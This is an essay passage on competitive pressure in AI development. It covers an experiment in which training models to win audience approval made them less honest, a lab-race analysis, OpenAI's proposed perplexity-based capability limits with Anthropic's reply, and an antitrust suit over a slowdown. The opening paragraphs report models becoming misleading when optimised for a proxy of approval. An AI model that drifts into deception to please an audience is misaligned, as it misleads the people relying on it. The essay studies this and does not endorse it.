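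The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, even when it is instructed to be truthful. It doesn't show that dishonesty makes messages more successful, since Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and hardly sold better. Researchers could test whether false claims cause the gains by removing them from the winning messages and checking whether the audience still prefers those messages.

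This is not blind selection either, because El and Zou wrote down the training objective, which was to make the audience's preferred messages more likely. The computer keeps the winners and discards the losers, as selection does, but it follows a rule that people chose and can rewrite, for example by adding a penalty for false claims. This is closer to Lo and Zhao's faulty evaluator, with the audience's approval used as a proxy for a good message.

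Competition would enter earlier, when companies decide whether to train their models like this. The experiment includes no companies, so it can't show whether honest ones would lose out. El and Zou report that when they tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job because OpenAI doesn't allow such training. They met no comparable barrier for sales or social media. So a company that sells AI had already given up some business to enforce a rule, though only in one of the three areas.

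### The race between laboratories

The race to build the most capable AI is a poor example of selection, though it is the case most people have in mind when they talk about Moloch. Only a handful of laboratories lead it, so luck can decide which of them survives, as drift does in a small population. Laboratories don't leave offspring, and although they borrow one another's methods, people choose what to borrow. Their leaders also publicly discuss where the race is going.

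Having few competitors can also change the incentives. On the lake with 1,000 farms, each farm bears only $1 of the $1,000 of damage it causes. If there were only three farms and each still caused $1,000 of damage, each would bear about $333 of it, so a $300 filter would pay for itself even if the other two kept polluting. Similarly, a laboratory bears more of the consequences of an accident if it is one of a few that the public and regulators would blame. It still doesn't bear all of them, so having few competitors weakens the trap but doesn't remove it.

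Leaders in AI have begun to argue about the rules of their competition. If competition worked like an adversary, we would expect them to be unable to do anything about those rules. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

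Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

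Optimizer language encourages predictions like Kaplan's last objection, that if one route is blocked, the pressure will reappear on another. This is a good reason to distrust any limit that relies on a single measure. But the laboratories' researchers would be the ones to find the other route, and one of them has described it before any limit exists. The people drafting an agreement can therefore add a second measure, whereas doctors get no such warning of how bacteria will adapt.

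A proposal and an offer to collaborate are still far from an agreement. Each company may prefer limits that suit its own models, and any agreement would also have to deal with laboratories that refused to join. The exchange shows that the participants can see the problem and discuss a remedy, but not yet that they can bind themselves to one.

They also face a legal obstacle. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for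 an exemption.

Antitrust law normally protects customers from companies that agree to compete less. Nintil gives a more favorable example of such cooperation. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were exhausting themselves competing for the same customers, so they decided to merge. An agreement among AI companies to slow down might protect the public, or it might protect the leading companies from newer ones, and courts have reason to ask which. Antitrust law is an obstacle in either case, but legislators can amend it.

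In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers to the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome regulators' guidance on what companies may discuss. If regulators give that guidance and the laboratories still can't agree, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.
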